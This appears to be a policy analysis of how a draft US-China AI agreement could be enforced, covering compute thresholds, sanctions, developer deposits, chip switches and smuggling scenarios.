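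The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other proposals set their first training threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues' review.

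An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would need consensus for any new decision, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work.

If one member state suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the Council then found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or "call for sanctions". As a last resort, it could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council.

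States would apply the sanctions, but the two enforcement articles do not require any state to do so. The articles also do not create a committee to keep a list of targets. Lawyers would read "call for" in a Security Council resolution as a request.

The consensus rule causes a bigger problem, because nothing in the articles on governance and disputes stops an accused member of the Executive Council from taking part in the decision. The United States and China could each block a finding against itself. A state may still take Protective Actions on its own judgement, without a finding. The Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so a superpower that had sabotaged its rival's data centre could block any criticism.

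Scher and colleagues chose this structure deliberately. They expect the United States and China to verify and enforce the agreement in parallel, because neither would trust anyone else to do it. That expectation is realistic, but the structure leaves the agency with little to enforce.

### What the agency could do at each step

| Step | What the agency could do itself | What it would need from states |
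|---|---|---|
| Establish a violation | Run cameras and meters in declared data centres, and rerun samples of their work | Entry to undeclared sites, chip sales records, intelligence |
| Decide on a response | Refuse to approve a training run, suspend a member's benefits | Laws that make its orders binding on companies |
| Name the target | Publish names, company numbers and chip serial numbers | Police work to find hidden owners |
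| Cut off money | Keep a deposit that it already holds | Account freezes, trade bans and seizures |
| Hear appeals | Appoint independent judges and give them its own files | Secret evidence, and national courts that respect the rulings |

An agency could do most of the routine checking itself. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. In a data centre, inspectors could also measure the power supply and rerun a sample of the declared computing work to check whether it gives the declared results.

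Undeclared sites are harder. Under the draft, the host must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that treaty's council vote to stop it. An AI agreement should copy that rule, although governments may still not request these inspections. No state requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because a government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish.

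The agency's response would be strongest where a company needed its permission in advance, because inspectors could refuse to approve a training run without anyone having to assemble a majority for sanctions. The United States and the United Kingdom used the same advantage against Iraq's oil surcharges.

The agency's list of targets could include chips, identified by serial number, as well as companies. A smuggler can register a new company in a day, but the serial number could still identify the chip, just as a ship's permanent number lets port officials recognise it under a new name.

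The draft lets only states start a dispute. A company whose assets had been frozen would have to either persuade a government to take up its case or sue in a national court itself. The court might demand evidence that the agency could not share, as in Kadi's case. The agency could appoint judges cleared to read secret files, but governments would have to agree beforehand to show them the intelligence behind an accusation.

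### Four ways to enforce an agreement

The agency could report violations to the Security Council and ask it to impose sanctions. This is the only one of the four designs that can legally bind countries that never joined the agreement, and it would use procedures that many governments and banks already have. It worked in the case of Iran, which the IAEA reported to the Council in February 2006 and the Council first sanctioned that December. But the United States and China would be giving Britain, France and Russia a veto too, so Russia could block sanctions against a laboratory even if Washington and Beijing agreed that it had to be stopped.

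Relying on US financial power would be much faster. The agency would publish its evidence, and the US Treasury could then threaten sanctions on the violator's banks, including banks in countries that ignored the agency. This approach would need no vote and hardly any new staff. However, the US government would choose the targets, and it would have little reason to choose an American developer. A treaty could oblige it to act on every finding, but a later president might leave the treaty, as Trump left the Iran deal. The US could also sanction the inspectors, as it has sanctioned International Criminal Court officials.

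A coalition could agree to apply a common list. Its members might promise to freeze the assets of anyone on it within a day of the agency naming them, unless a large majority objected. If the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom all joined, a listed company would struggle to make payments in dollars, euros, yen or pounds. No single government could veto a name, and the others could continue if one left. They could also inspect each other's banks, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions an earlier suggestion to use the task force as a model for coordinating oversight of computing power without a formal treaty.

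A listed company could, however, move its business to countries outside the coalition, which would have no duty to apply the list, just as they have no duty to answer the states that now monitor North Korea. The EU would also find it hard to join, because an automatic list would take away each member government's veto over new sanctions.

Under the last design, the agency would hold deposits from developers or states and control benefits they wanted, such as access to shared computing power. It could penalise a violator without asking any bank or government to act. The IAEA's technical aid was worth too little for this to work on North Korea or Iran. AI chips are worth far more, and Scher and colleagues propose that only members be allowed to own them in large numbers. But the agency could not penalise anyone this way if they had never paid a deposit or taken a benefit, and the deposits would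 have to be very large.

### How large a deposit would have to be

Suppose a developer has paid a deposit D and could gain G by breaking the rules. If it cheats, it loses the deposit with probability p. Assume that it keeps its gain even if it is caught. Cheating then costs it pD on average, so a developer that cares only about money will obey if pD is greater than G, that is, if the deposit is larger than G/p.

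The figures below are illustrative. They assume a gain of $10 billion.

| Chance of losing the deposit | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $11.1 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion |

A violator is less likely to lose its deposit than to be detected, because the agency's members must also agree to keep the deposit. If inspectors detect half of all violations and members agree in only half of those cases, the chance of losing the deposit is 25 percent, and the required deposit doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion. A voting rule that lets one government protect a violator can therefore be as damaging as poor inspection.

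The deposit could be smaller if the agency could also take away the gain, for instance by making the developer delete a forbidden model. The developer would then profit only if it escaped detection, and with a 50 percent chance of detection, any deposit above $10 billion would be enough. But a model is a set of computer files, so the agency could hardly be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

The largest companies could afford a $20 billion deposit. Fortune reported in October 2026, in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...", that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion. The deposit would be about 9 percent of Amazon's figure and 14 percent of Meta's. It would earn interest, so if the agency's fund returned 4 percent a year and the company could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the deposit would cost the company $1.2 billion a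 year. A start-up could not pay $20 billion, so the agency would have to set deposits according to how much computing power each developer used.

Managing the deposits would be harder for the agency than paying them would be for the companies. Five deposits would come to $100 billion, and each would be roughly forty times the IAEA's regular annual budget of a little over €400 million. The agency would need far better auditors than the UN had for Iraq's oil money. The US government could freeze the fund if it were kept in New York, so dividing the money among central banks in several countries would be safer.

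The formula does not work for a state that wants a military advantage, because G is no longer a sum of money. A government might accept any financial loss to get a decisive weapon before its rival. It might also expect to be strong enough afterwards to demand its deposit back. A government that fears its rival is cheating may also think that obeying the rules is the greater risk.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia had probably not expected to lose access to so much, so the case is weak evidence of whether a known penalty would have deterred it. But the freeze, which was fifteen times the size of the $20 billion deposit, did not make Russia withdraw.

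### Controlling chips instead of money

Denying a developer chips stops it from training a large model, whereas a fine works only if the violator cares about the money. Chips are also easier to control than bank balances in some ways, because few companies can make the best ones and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

Under the draft agreement, inspectors could ignore people who own only a few chips and concentrate on large data centres, because sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. The draft would also allow chips with a remote switch, so that the Executive Council could turn them off if it could not verify how a country was using them.

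Scher and colleagues mention stronger options they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Or countries could put important data centres on the territory of a third country, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. The hardware would then act as a deposit, and it may suit a state better than cash because a state that left would lose the equipment it needed to cheat.

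The members have to decide who can use any switch that turns off a country's chips. If using it takes everyone's consent, that country can refuse. If one government can use it alone, it could shut down a rival's hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute. Requiring a majority would avoid both problems, except in a council of two, where a majority means both members.

The monitoring technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues concede that owners could probably get around remote monitoring on current chips, so inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off. Smuggled chips would also be hard to catch because, unlike nuclear material, they give off no radiation for border detectors to find.

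Better software could slowly make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², and sixteen H100s could train it in nine days. This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much harder to police than a data centre.

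An agency that controlled chips would still borrow its power from states. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Depending on several governments would be an improvement on depending mainly on Washington, but China also makes its own chips and would have to let foreigners monitor or switch off those too.

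### Three possible violators

A newly registered company might buy 1,000 chips, claim that they are for a local data centre and resell them to a banned laboratory. The Security Council would be too slow, since the company could close before a committee had read the evidence. The US Treasury could scare the company's bank into dropping it within days, but the owners could register another company. A coalition's common list would help more if it included the owners and the serial numbers of the missing chips.

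The company would never have joined the agreement or paid a deposit, but a chip seller could charge a deposit on each chip and return it in stages as long as the chip stayed in its permitted location. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. If smuggling earned an extra $10,000 per chip and the chance of losing the deposit was 50 percent, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000 to make smuggling unprofitable on average. These numbers are also illustrative, but the formula suits this case because smugglers are motivated by profit.

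Better detection would make the deposit cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a method, not yet used for export controls, that measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server at a known location. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The buyer would lose the deposit if the chip answered too late or not at all, though police would still have to find the smugglers.

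A laboratory in a country outside the agreement would be harder to stop, because the country would have paid no deposit and could refuse inspectors. The Security Council could still order sanctions if no permanent member vetoed them. American or coalition sanctions would hurt a private laboratory much more than a state one. Refusing to sell chips to the laboratory would probably work best, and the draft agreement would require members to do this. Members could also stop renting it computing power over the internet.

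If the laboratory had already stockpiled enough chips, only its own government or an attack could stop it. Under the draft, members may attack as a last resort, and the other members should not retaliate. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not signed it, and the UN Charter's ban on the use of force prevails over other agreements. Scher and colleagues rely on the right to self-defence in Article 51, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before one happens. A training run is far from an armed attack, so the country could reasonably call the strike an act of aggression.

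None of the four designs is likely to work against the United States or China. Either country could veto UN sanctions and afford to lose a deposit. The US Treasury would not punish its own government, and cutting off China's largest banks would hurt much of the world economy. A coalition without the United States could freeze an American developer's money in Europe and Japan, and the Netherlands could stop exporting chipmaking machines. But these governments would risk American retaliation, and many depend on the United States for defence.

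Switches in each other's data centres could have an immediate effect if both countries had agreed to install them and neither had found a way to disable them. Otherwise, either country's main reason to keep to the agreement would be that the other could leave too. The United States left a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. The draft requires a country to give twelve months' notice and give up its large chip clusters before leaving, but a superpower that had decided to race might ignore both requirements.

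An agency could do little to punish such a government, but it could make a mistaken accusation less likely. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both countries. If the United States suspected a secret training run in China, the two governments could at least start from the same power readings and inspection records. The agency could collect this evidence with its own staff and equipment, as long as both governments kept letting it in.
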